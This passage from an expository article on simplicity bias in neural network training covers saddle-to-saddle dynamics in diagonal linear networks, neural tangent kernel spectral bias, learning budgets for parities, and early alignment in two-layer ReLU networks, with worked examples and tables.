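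Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, computed every saddle and every jump time in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. At each saddle, some coefficients are zero and the others give the best fit possible without them. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022) uses the same best fits to follow training between jumps.

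The jump times follow from a running score for each input. The score starts at 0 and changes at a rate equal to the correlation between that input and the current error, with time measured in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. An input's coefficient can be positive only while its score is 1, can be negative only while its score is −1, and is zero while the score is in between. When a score reaches 1 or −1, the network jumps to the next saddle.

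In an example adapted from theirs, the target is $-0.2x_1 + 2x_2$. The inputs have variances 1 and 0.1 and covariance 0.2, and the loss is half the average squared error.

| Time, in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ | Coefficients | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.7 | (0.2, 0) | 0.12 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | 0.012 |
| after 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 |

The input $x_1$ correlates with the output slightly more than $x_2$ does (0.20 against 0.16), so its coefficient switches on first. The coefficient is positive, which is the wrong sign, because $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$ and picks up its effect. Once $x_2$ switches on, the coefficient of $x_1$ should be negative, but its score first has to fall from 1 to −1. The coefficient stays at zero during that fall and then becomes negative.

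Complexity therefore doesn't always grow during training. In the example, the number of non-zero coefficients goes 0, 1, 1, 2, and Pesme and Flammarion show that it can fall on other data. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves, for a class of models with diagonal weights, that each stage adds at most one new coordinate, but this doesn't rule out others dropping out at the same stage. It is safer to say that new components enter one at a time and that earlier ones may later drop out.

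### Larger starts and unbalanced layers

The tendency to learn strong modes before weak ones weakens gradually as the starting weights grow. In the two-layer example with strengths 3 and 1, if both modes start at 0.000001, the weak mode is at 0.03% of its final strength when the strong one passes 90%. If both start at 0.1, the weak mode is already at 42% by then.

How small the initial weights must be depends on the width $w$. Jacot and colleagues gave the weights a variance of $w^{-\gamma}$ and let the width grow. For $\gamma$ below 1, a wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and it trains in the lazy regime with no bias toward low rank. For $\gamma$ above 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum, and the plateaus lengthen as the network widens. At $\gamma = 1$, plateaus still occur, but their length hardly depends on width. A bias toward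 low rank therefore comes with longer training, and the training time becomes infinite in the limit where the theory is cleanest.

In diagonal networks, the starting scale also changes which solution training reaches. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019) fully analysed a simple two-layer model and showed that changing this scale moves it between the lazy and rich regimes. When many sets of coefficients fit the data, training from a small start finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have many zeros. With a large start, training instead finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which usually spreads the weight over all inputs.

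The balance between layers matters as well as their overall size. A large imbalance puts a two-layer linear network in the lazy regime, as the single-mode equation showed. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, asked whether this depends on which layer is heavier. Their smallest model has one hidden unit and computes $a\,(w\cdot x)$. If both layers have the same learning rate, its neural tangent kernel for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

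$$a^2\,(x\cdot x') + (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x').$$

When $a$ is much larger in magnitude than $w$, the earlier layer $w$ learns faster. But the kernel's first term then dominates and barely changes, so the network stays lazy. Kunin and colleagues found that fast feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers.

In a ReLU network, unlike a linear one, $w$ also determines which inputs activate the unit, so the features change quickly when $w$ turns quickly. Kunin and colleagues trained a wide two-layer ReLU network on data from a narrow one. Feature learning was fastest, and test error lowest, when the initial weights were small overall and the output weights were larger than the input weights. In two dimensions, the hidden units of the wide network then lined up closely with those of the narrow one. With the imbalance reversed at the same small scale, they did not line up at all. An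 unbalanced start can therefore speed up feature learning, but only if the earlier layer controls something that a linear layer cannot, such as which inputs activate a unit.

### When the final solution has low rank too

A network that passes through low-rank maps during training can still end at a map of higher rank. With whitened inputs and every output observed, the input-output correlation matrix $C$ is the only linear map that minimises the loss. Given enough hidden units, training from a small random start converges to $C$, so the final rank is the rank of $C$. In the example with two modes, the network has rank 1 only on the plateau. Li and colleagues prove more generally, for two-layer factorisations with a convex loss, that if no rank-1 matrix minimises the loss, gradient flow from a random start does not converge to the rank-1 saddle, however small the start.

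The network can keep its low rank if training stops early, on a plateau, or if the target itself has low rank. Noise in the labels undermines the second option because it adds weak modes to $C$, which the network eventually fits, though slowly. With two layers and $u_0 = 0.000001$, a noise mode of strength 0.1 reaches half strength at $t = 58$, while a real mode of strength 1 gets there at $t = 6.9$.

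The low rank can also last when the data are incomplete, because many maps then fit equally well and training stops at the first one it reaches. The standard test is matrix completion, in which a network is trained on some entries of a matrix and predicts the others. Jacot and colleagues used a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 with 20% of its entries visible. The error on the hidden entries approached zero when training began from a small start. Starts in the lazy regime led to solutions of almost full rank that did no better than filling the gaps with zeros.

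Arora and colleagues instead varied the depth, using 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Networks with three or four layers recovered the matrix much better than two-layer networks when few entries were visible, and all of them did well when many were. Smaller starting weights changed the results for two layers but not for three, as one would expect if only the two-layer network's starting weights were still too large.

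A low-rank solution can have large entries and a large nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues used a 4-by-4 matrix to refute an earlier conjecture that two-layer networks with tiny starting weights find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The matrix has six visible entries, each equal to 1 or 100. A rank-2 solution fits them with a nuclear norm of 400 and no entry above 100. As the starting weights shrink toward zero, gradient flow instead finds a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002, which fills some of the missing entries with 10,000.

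## Networks that behave as a fixed kernel: smooth functions are learned first

A non-linear network in the lazy regime can fit far more than linear maps, yet it trains like linear regression. The modes are now the eigenfunctions of its neural tangent kernel (NTK), and a component of the target counts as simple if its eigenvalue is large. For common networks and evenly spread inputs, the simple components are the smooth ones.

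### From gradient steps to a kernel

Let $f(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be its error on training example $i$. If the loss is half the average squared error over $n$ examples, gradient flow moves the weights according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, in the training set or not, changes at the rate

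$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

Here $K$ is the NTK. The equation is exact for every network, but $K$ normally changes with the weights, so the equation has no general solution. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A constant kernel amounts to replacing the network by its linear approximation around the starting weights $w_0$:

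$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

With unlimited data, the sum over examples becomes an average over the input distribution. An eigenfunction $\varphi_k$ of the kernel is a function that this averaging only rescales:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\varphi_k(x')\big] = \lambda_k\,\varphi_k(x).$$

Expanding the error in eigenfunctions, with coefficients $e_k$, gives a separate equation for each of them:

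$$\frac{de_k}{dt} = -\lambda_k e_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k(t) = e_k(0)\,\exp(-\lambda_k t).$$

Linear regression is the special case $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'$, in which the eigenvalues are the variances of the inputs. As in regression, the size of a component in the target has no effect on how fast the network learns it. The errors on a finite training set follow the same law, with the eigenvectors of the matrix with entries $K(x_i,x_j)/n$ in place of the eigenfunctions.

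### When the kernel stays fixed

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and an output divided by $\sqrt m$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(b_j\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the weights start at random values of ordinary size. Each unit contributes a term of order $1/m$ to the kernel, so the kernel is an average over units. In a wide network this average is close to a fixed value whatever the random draw. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, give the typical gap as about $1/\sqrt m$.

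Training also barely changes the average. The output's gradient with respect to any one weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so moving that weight by $1/\sqrt m$ changes the output by order $1/m$. If all $m$ weights move so as to bring the output closer to its target, these changes add up to order 1. The network can therefore fit its data while each unit stays almost the same.

Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on the output scaling as well as the width $m$. If the output is divided by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, each weight must move by an amount of order 1 to change the output appreciably, so the kernel changes at any width. Bowman and Montúfar add that the depth must stay constant as the layers widen.

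A large output scale has the same effect as a large width. Consider a model with two weights and output $c\,(a^2-b^2)\,x$, where $a$ and $b$ both start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The target is $x$. Gradient flow keeps the product $ab$ equal to 1 while $a^2-b^2$ grows to $1/c$. The kernel is proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which rises from 2 to $\sqrt{4+1/c^2}$. It increases fivefold for $c = 0.1$, by 12% for $c = 1$, and by only 0.1% for $c = 10$. Training stays closer to the lazy regime when $c$ is larger because the weights have to move less to fit the target.

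### Why smooth functions have large eigenvalues

Applying the kernel to a function gives, at each input $x$, an average of the function's values over the inputs, with most weight on inputs similar to $x$. Averaging leaves a slowly varying function almost unchanged but cancels a rapidly oscillating one, so slowly varying functions have larger eigenvalues.

For a wide two-layer ReLU network without biases, this can be worked out exactly. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, give its kernel when both layers train and all inputs have length 1. In terms of the angle $\theta$ between two inputs, it is

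$$K(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\Big[\,3(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta + 2\sin\theta\,\Big].$$

If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and each eigenvalue is a Fourier coefficient of $K$. The table gives the eigenvalues and the time each wave's error takes to fall by 99%. The last column is for the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2)$, which is smooth everywhere.

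| Frequency | ReLU eigenvalue | Time to fall by 99% | Gaussian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 12 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 45 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0 | never | 0.0082 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 490 | 0.0010 |
| 6 | 0.0034 | 1,360 | 0.000008 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 4,240 | 0.0000000001 |

The zero at frequency 3 occurs because the network has no biases. A ReLU unit computes $z/2 + |z|/2$, so without biases the network is always a linear function plus a function with equal values at $x$ and $-x$. Waves of frequency 3, or any other odd frequency above 1, are neither. Adding biases removes this restriction.

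How fast the eigenvalues fall depends on the shape of the kernel near $\theta = 0$. The ReLU kernel has a corner there, because a ReLU has a corner, and the Fourier coefficients of a function with a corner fall as the inverse square of the frequency. Activations such as tanh have no corner and give smooth kernels, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power of the frequency, like those of the Gaussian kernel. Spectral bias is therefore stronger in networks with smooth activations. A wave of frequency 10 takes 93 times as long to learn as one of frequency 2 with the ReLU kernel, which is slow but possible, and about 500 million times as long with the Gaussian kernel.

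With more input dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere and the waves become spherical harmonics, which are polynomials restricted to the sphere and grouped by degree. The kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so rotating the sphere doesn't change it, and all harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. Bietti and Mairal showed that, for inputs with $D$ coordinates, the ReLU eigenvalues at high degree $k$ are at least of order $k^{-D}$, and Cao and colleagues extended their analysis.

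High-degree harmonics are learned slowly in high dimensions because so many of them share an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to the average of $K(x,x)$, which is fixed, so an eigenvalue shared by $N$ functions is at most that average divided by $N$. The number of harmonics of degree $k$ grows roughly as $D^k$, so their shared eigenvalue is at most of order $D^{-k}$.

The same reasoning applies to strings of bits. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. *Spectral methods* describes these parities as the Fourier functions of bit strings, and treats parities of many bits as the rough ones because flipping any one of those bits reverses the sign. Yang and Salman analysed the NTK on such inputs in 2019. If a kernel depends only on how many bits two inputs have in common, the parities are its eigenfunctions, and parities of the same number of bits share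 an eigenvalue.

The next table shows results for the ReLU kernel on strings of 50 random bits, scaled to length 1, with a constant extra input of 1 that acts as a bias.

| Bits in the parity | Number of parities | Eigenvalue | Time to fall by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.022 | 210 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.00016 | 29,000 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.0000018 | 2,500,000 |

Each additional bit slows learning by a factor of around 100.

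### Uneven inputs and other activations

The eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution, because the averaging that defines them gives more weight to inputs that occur often. Where the data are dense, more examples push the output towards the target. With a ReLU kernel in one dimension, the network learns rapid oscillations at a local rate roughly proportional to the density divided by the square of the frequency, so where the density is four times as high, it can fit waves of twice the frequency in the same time. Basri and others analysed uneven densities in one dimension in 2020. Bowman and Montúfar summarise their work as showing that the leading eigenfunctions are the low frequencies when inputs are evenly spread, and the smoother components when they are not.

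Whether a function counts as "simple" therefore depends on where the examples lie as well as on how smooth it is. The network may learn a smooth function late if the function varies mainly where examples are scarce, and may learn a function with fine detail early if that detail lies where examples are dense.

The activation function can weaken this order or remove it. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* compares ReLU units with "Hat" units, whose output rises linearly from 0 to 1, falls linearly back to 0, and is 0 everywhere else. In its theoretical model, the units are evenly spaced along an interval and only the output weights are trained, so the kernel is fixed. For ReLU units, the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest grows as the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the width makes the slowest component 16 times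 slower relative to the fastest. For Hat units scaled to match their spacing, the ratio stays bounded as the width grows. Each Hat unit overlaps only with its neighbours, so each output weight affects only a small piece of the function, and fine detail is about as easy to fit as a broad trend.

The accompanying experiment fitted $\sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$ on 201 evenly spaced points with networks of 8,000 hidden units. The tanh and ReLU networks learned the lower frequencies first, and the Hat network did not. Two features of the design weaken the comparison with the theory. All the weights were trained, and the Hat network's weights started with a standard deviation of 0.8, against 0.1 for the other two, so the networks differed in more than their activation. The starting weights alone can affect spectral bias, and the paper cites an earlier NTK analysis in which a network with sigmoid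 units lost its spectral bias under a suitable initialisation.

Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, used the strong bias of smooth activations toward smooth functions to reconstruct correlation functions, which describe how quantities at different points of a physical system vary together. They gave a small network a symmetry condition, the function's behaviour near one end of an interval, and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, yet the trained network came within a few percent of the physical one in all their examples. They used only tanh and GELU, which are smooth, because ReLU networks gave rougher functions and poorer matches. The method works because the physical functions are unusually smooth. Its success supports a bias toward smooth solutions but gives no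 direct evidence about the order in which the network fits the components.

### Finite networks, and inputs outside the training set

Real networks have finite width, so the kernel changes slightly during training. Cao and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent still learns the components in the same order. With enough examples, the training error in the components with the largest eigenvalues shrinks at least as fast as the rate set by the smallest of those eigenvalues, until a small error remains. The width needed grows with the training time and with the inverse of that smallest eigenvalue. So a network may be too narrow to fit the whole target but still learn the target's leading components at this rate.

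They tested the learning order on a network with 4,096 hidden units and 1,000 training inputs, spread evenly over the unit sphere in ten dimensions. The target was a sum of three polynomials of degrees 1, 2 and 4, each varying along its own random direction. They left out the higher odd degrees because those eigenvalues are zero for a network without biases. From the formula for $K$, the eigenvalues for degrees 1, 2 and 4 are 0.075, 0.0057 and 0.000056. With unlimited data, degree 2 should take 13 times as long to learn as degree 1, and degree 4 should take 100 times as long as degree 2. The network learned the components in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger coefficients. On a logarithmic scale, the errors fell in nearly straight lines, as expected for exponential decay, although the curves oscillated heavily late in training and had to be smoothed.

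Cao and colleagues then changed the input distribution. In one variant, inputs were three times as likely to fall on one half of the sphere as on the other. In two others, inputs came from stretched Gaussian distributions or mixtures of them. The polynomials are no longer exact eigenfunctions in these cases, but the network still learned the lower-degree ones faster.

These results concern errors on the training examples. Bowman and Montúfar asked whether the error over the whole input distribution follows the same order. They bounded the difference, at each point in training, between the function a real network has learned and the one an infinitely wide network with unlimited data would have learned. The bound is tightest for the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. It covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, provided the activation is smooth,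 which excludes ReLU. The width only has to grow in proportion to the number of examples, whereas earlier results for arbitrary labels needed it to grow as a higher power of that number.

The guarantee covers the early part of training. To keep the gap equally small for ten times as long, the theorem requires 10,000 times the width and 100 times as many examples. Functions with small eigenvalues take a long time to learn, so the guarantee soon stops applying to them. This matters in practice because real spectra are very uneven. Bowman and Montúfar found a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones when they computed the NTK for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a wide two-layer network on CIFAR-10.

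### How many examples each function needs

The same eigenvalues determine a second order, by amount of data. Suppose a network with a fixed kernel starts with zero output and trains until it fits $n$ examples exactly. If $G$ is the matrix with entries $K(x_i,x_j)$, the final function is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} K(x,x_i)\,(G^{-1})_{ij}\,y_j .$$

Now let the target be a single eigenfunction $\varphi_k$, and let $L_k$ be the coefficient of $\varphi_k$ in the trained function. It is 1 if the network has recovered the whole function and 0 if it has recovered none of it. Inserting the target into the formula gives

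$$L_k = \lambda_k\sum_{i,j}\varphi_k(x_i)\,(G^{-1})_{ij}\,\varphi_k(x_j).$$

The kernel can be written as $K(x,x') = \sum_k\lambda_k\varphi_k(x)\varphi_k(x')$. Summing $L_k$ over all eigenfunctions therefore turns the right-hand side into the trace of $G^{-1}G$, and

$$\sum_k L_k = n .$$

With $n$ examples, the kernel has a total capacity of $n$ to divide among its eigenfunctions, and the division doesn't depend on the labels. Cao and colleagues make the same point less formally, arguing that $n$ examples can't be expected to determine $n$ or more independent components of a target.

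Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan worked out learning curves for kernel regression in 2020, and Canatar and others developed the theory further in 2021. For random examples, a standard approximation to the division is

$$L_k \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + C},$$

where $C$ takes whatever value makes the total equal $n$. More data lowers $C$, so eigenfunctions become learnable in order of their eigenvalues. The network has learned a function well only if its eigenvalue is above both $C$ and roughly $1/t$, the cutoff set by the training time. Too few examples and too short a run therefore remove the same functions first.

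The two cutoffs interact in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from noisy copies of training images. In *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues computed the kernel's eigenvalues when each training image appears with several different noise patterns. The eigenvalues fall into two groups, with the large ones corresponding to global features of the images and the smallest ones to the noise on individual copies. If the number of images $n$ is a large multiple of the number of input dimensions $d$, the network takes about $n/d$ times as long to memorise as to learn the global features, so early stopping can prevent memorisation. This derivation assumes a fixed kernel, but the two groups also appeared in U-Nets, a common image architecture, trained well outside the lazy regime. A penalty on the small-eigenvalue group reduced memorisation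 in these U-Nets too, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the presence of the two groups alone.

### Fifty bits, of which three matter

The budget exposes the main weakness of fixed kernels. Let the inputs be 50 random bits and the target the parity of three of them. There are 19,600 possible sets of three. The kernel of a wide, randomly initialised network treats all input positions alike, so on average over training sets every three-bit parity receives the same share $L$. The shares can't add up to more than $n$, and hence

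$$L \le \frac{n}{19{,}600}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the network recovers at most 5% of the target, however long it trains. The true figure is lower because other functions use part of the budget. For the ReLU kernel with biases, the approximation gives the following shares.

| Examples | One-bit parity | Two-bit parity | Three-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
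| 100,000 | 100% | 99% | 58% |

At 10,000 examples, parities of four or more bits take up about two thirds of the budget because there are around $10^{15}$ of them, though each receives almost nothing. As a result, recovering half of a three-bit parity takes about 74,000 examples, nearly four times the number of three-bit parities.

The target contains little information. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. Testing all 19,600 sets against 20 noiseless examples would leave only the right one with a probability above 98%. The kernel needs many more examples almost entirely because it cannot give the relevant bits more weight than the others.

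More training or a wider network does not help. Bowman and Montúfar state that the bias of a network in this regime depends only on its architecture and the input distribution. The labels determine how much of each eigenfunction the network should learn, but they can't change which ones are easy. Even if the first thousand labels clearly depended on bits 4, 17 and 32, the kernel would still weight all 50 positions equally. A less symmetric kernel could favour some sets of three, but only by giving less weight to others, and someone would have to choose the favoured sets in advance.

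Real tasks may be easier for a kernel than a parity of three hidden bits, which has no smooth, large-eigenvalue components. A target made mostly of such components needs far fewer examples. The parity example shows a kernel's limit on targets that depend on a few inputs in a way that can't be detected from any single input or pair of inputs. To learn these targets from fewer examples, a network has to strengthen its weights from the relevant inputs, which changes the kernel.

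### A kernel that moves first and then settles

One reply is that if the kernel adapts early in training and then stays nearly constant, the equations for a fixed kernel describe the rest of training, with a kernel that already reflects the labels.

Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway measured this in *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), with a network that physicists use to infer how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons. The network has 763 weights and two hidden layers of tanh units. It takes a momentum fraction $x$ and its logarithm as inputs and returns eight functions of $x$. The researchers trained 120 copies by plain gradient descent on 2,968 synthetic measurements. They generated these from known functions, so that they could check the answer, and added noise.

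The kernel changed quickly at first, as new eigenvalues rose above a numerical threshold, and then its largest eigenvalues stayed roughly constant. Chiefa and colleagues fixed the kernel at its step 15,000 value and solved the linear equations from fresh random starts. The solutions closely followed the trained networks for most of the eight functions. The fixed kernel had about 106 modes, whose learning times also depended on how tightly the measurements constrained them. By step 20,000 the solution had learned about 30 modes, enough to recover the true functions within their uncertainties. When they continued the solution to 10 million steps, it learned the remaining modes and the fit became much worse, because those modes mostly carried noise from the data.

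This run supports the reply less than it first appears to, because the kernel from step 0 also tracked the training and recovered the true functions, even though the weights moved by about 60% of their original overall size. So with standard starting weights, the early change in the kernel made little difference.

The change in the kernel did matter when the starting weights were much smaller. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs, so the kernel at the smallest starting scale had only 15 modes, compared with 77 at the standard scale, and those 15 could not represent the true functions. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply. At the smallest scale, 22 of the 120 networks were still on the plateau after 20,000 steps. The initial kernel predicted the plateau but not the drop. Most of the training time went into acquiring a suitable kernel. When the final kernel was used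 from the first step, it came close to the true functions within 500 steps, while the real network was still on its plateau.

A network can therefore build its kernel in one phase of training and use it in a second. The equations in this section describe the second phase well, but they don't predict which kernel the first phase will produce or how long it will take. The proton problem had only one input variable, $x$, so the network had no irrelevant inputs to ignore. For the 50-bit parity, by contrast, the number of examples needed would depend almost entirely on the first phase, in which the network has to find the three relevant bits.

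## Two-layer ReLU networks: few directions first, and sometimes only those

Unlike a network in the lazy regime, a ReLU network with small initial weights changes its kernel from the start of training. Its hidden units first turn towards a few directions determined by the data, then grow. Units that point the same way are equivalent to a single unit, so even a very wide network at first computes a function that a few units could express. A function is simple here if it needs few units or, when the input is a single number, if it has few kinks.

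### Turning before growing

A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so under squared loss the error on example $k$ is close to $-y_k$ whatever the individual units do. Each unit then follows its own equations,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,D(w), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = w\cdot D(w), \qquad D(w) = \frac1n\sum_{k:\;w\cdot x_k>0} y_k\,x_k .$$

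The sum runs only over the examples that activate the unit, so $D$ depends on the direction of $w$ but not on its length. Suppose the two layers start balanced, so that $|a|$ equals the length of $w$. For a unit with positive $a$, the direction $u$ and the length $r$ of its weight vector obey

$$\frac{du}{dt} = D - (u\cdot D)\,u, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = (u\cdot D)\,r .$$

For negative $a$, both right-hand sides change sign. The turning speed does not depend on $r$, but growing from a small length $\lambda$ to an ordinary one takes time of order $\ln(1/\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the units therefore finish turning while the output is still close to zero. They settle in extremal directions, where $D$ is parallel to $u$.

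Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, first described this early alignment. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on five points, with inputs from −2 to 2 and targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Each unit had a bias and a single input, so its output was flat on one side of some point, called its kink, and sloped on the other. When the starting weights were small, the kinks moved and lined up with one another while the loss hardly changed. The loss then fell, and the network usually ended up joining the five points with straight lines. Larger starting weights gave a curve with many more bends.

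Maennel and colleagues concluded that, in the limit of small initial weights, a network of any width ends at one of finitely many functions determined by the data. For $K$ training points with one-dimensional inputs, these functions have at most $2K+1$ kinks. An aligned unit grows at a rate equal to the length of its $D$, so the strongest directions affect the network's output first, much as the strongest modes do in a linear network.

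Their argument was partly heuristic. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proved the alignment for starting weights of finite size and networks of any width, except for a small share of units that turn too slowly to control. Nearly all the earlier analyses the paper surveys involve data with only one or two extremal directions.

### Three points that a wide network fails to fit

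Consider three training points, with inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and targets 1, 3 and 2. A constant second input of 1 serves as the bias, so the input vectors are $(-0.5, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. All the targets are positive, and any two of these vectors have a positive dot product. A unit with positive $a$ that responds to one of the points is therefore pushed towards responding to all three, and then

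$$D = \tfrac13\big[\,1\,(-0.5,1) + 3\,(0,1) + 2\,(0.5,1)\,\big] = (0.17,\; 2).$$

This is the only extremal direction, and its kink lies at $x=-12$, far outside the data. A unit whose weights start at length 0.001 and point 50 degrees away from that direction is within 7 degrees of it at $t=1$, while its length has grown only to 0.006. Units with negative $a$ turn the other way until no training point activates them, after which their gradient is zero and they stay fixed.

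Every remaining unit responds to all three points, so between those points the network computes a straight line. Training fits the best line, $2+x$, and stops, with the loss down from 2.33 to 0.25. The remaining errors are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. They average to zero and are uncorrelated with the input, so the gradient is zero for any unit that responds to all three points. Fitting all three points would require a unit that responds to only some of them, and none is left. Adding more units doesn't help, because they turn in the same way.

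The example depends on very small initial weights. With larger initial weights, the output becomes sizeable while some units still respond to only one or two data points, and those units can fit the remaining errors. Maennel and colleagues noted that the limit of vanishing initial weights is too strict for this kind of data.

### Training that stops short of the data

Many theorists expected sufficiently wide networks to reach zero training loss. Proofs exist for the lazy regime and, under some conditions, for infinitely wide networks in the rich regime. The rich-regime proofs need units that point in every direction, but early alignment can leave some directions without units. In their paper on early alignment, Boursier and Flammarion treated the resulting failure to fit the data as a drawback of the bias.

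The same failure can be an advantage when the labels are noisy. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied labels that follow a linear rule plus random noise. With few examples, the noise can create many extremal directions. They cite an earlier count of about $2^n$ for $n$ mutually perpendicular inputs. With many examples, the noise averages out of $D$ and leaves two directions, which point along the true rule and opposite to it if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

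They proved that if the number of examples is at least of order $d^3\log d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, a network of any width ends close to the ordinary least-squares line. The proof follows training through three stages:

1. The units with positive output weights align with one direction and those with negative output weights with the other.
2. Each group grows as if it were a single unit, until it reaches the least-squares fit on its own half of the data.
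3. The network settles at this solution, which is a local minimum of the training loss.

If the network had interpolated the data, fitting every noisy label exactly, its test error would have stayed above the noise level however many examples it had. It instead reaches the least-squares solution, whose excess test error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. More training does not change this outcome, so the benefit does not require early stopping.

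The theorem assumes that no data lie near the plane where the linear rule gives zero, and that the starting weights force every unit to align. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both conditions in an experiment with 10,000 hidden units and five input dimensions. With fewer than about 3,000 training examples, the network interpolated the data, and with more it stopped near the least-squares solution. At 5,000 examples, 91% of the units had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with the least-squares direction, compared with 31% at 500. The few misaligned units lowered the training loss slightly and left the test loss a little above that of least squares.

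A threshold of 3,000 examples for five dimensions is high, and reaching it would be of little benefit if the true rule were not linear. In the three-point example, the network's line is a good answer only if the middle target of 3 contains noise.

The mechanism behind the threshold is also not fully settled. Other researchers argue that networks fail to interpolate because large gradient steps make the interpolating solutions unstable. Boursier and Flammarion still saw the failure with very small steps, so step size can't be the whole cause. But their own explanation, based on lost directions, applies only to ReLU and leaky ReLU, and they saw similar results with GELU, which is smooth.

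### Ignoring a feature that works

The bias can do harm even when the training labels contain no noise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. One dataset has 50 coordinates. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, and each of the other 49 is divided into five bands that alternate between the classes. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs when a classifier uses that feature. The first coordinate needs one piece, and each of the others needs four. They rotated the data at random so that the coordinates were not aligned with the network's inputs.

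To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which keeps the range of values but breaks the feature's link to the label. They then measured the AUC, which is 1 when the network's outputs rank the two classes perfectly and 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance.

| Feature shuffled | AUC |
|---|---|
| The simple coordinate | 0.5 |
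| All 49 complex coordinates | 1.0 |

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result. Having 249 complex coordinates instead of 49 made no difference. When the simple coordinate was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the bands, so they were able to learn them.

A test with images showed the same pattern. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the images by the digit alone, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

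In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. Other coordinates, with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new data, and shuffling the simple coordinate reduced this to chance. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples that the simple coordinate could not classify.

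### Why the linear feature wins, and when it might not

Early alignment explains a small version of this experiment. Half the examples lie at $(c, 0)$ with label 1, and a quarter each lie at $(-c, 1)$ and $(-c, -1)$ with label −1. The sign of the first coordinate gives the label, and so does whether the second coordinate is zero. The usual classification losses give the same $D$ as squared loss, up to a constant factor.

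For $c = 2$, the only extremal directions are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. A unit along $(-1,0)$ responds to both clusters with label −1, and their effects on its second coordinate cancel. A network that uses only the first coordinate makes the same error on both clusters, so the effects still cancel after the unit has grown, and the network never starts using the second coordinate.

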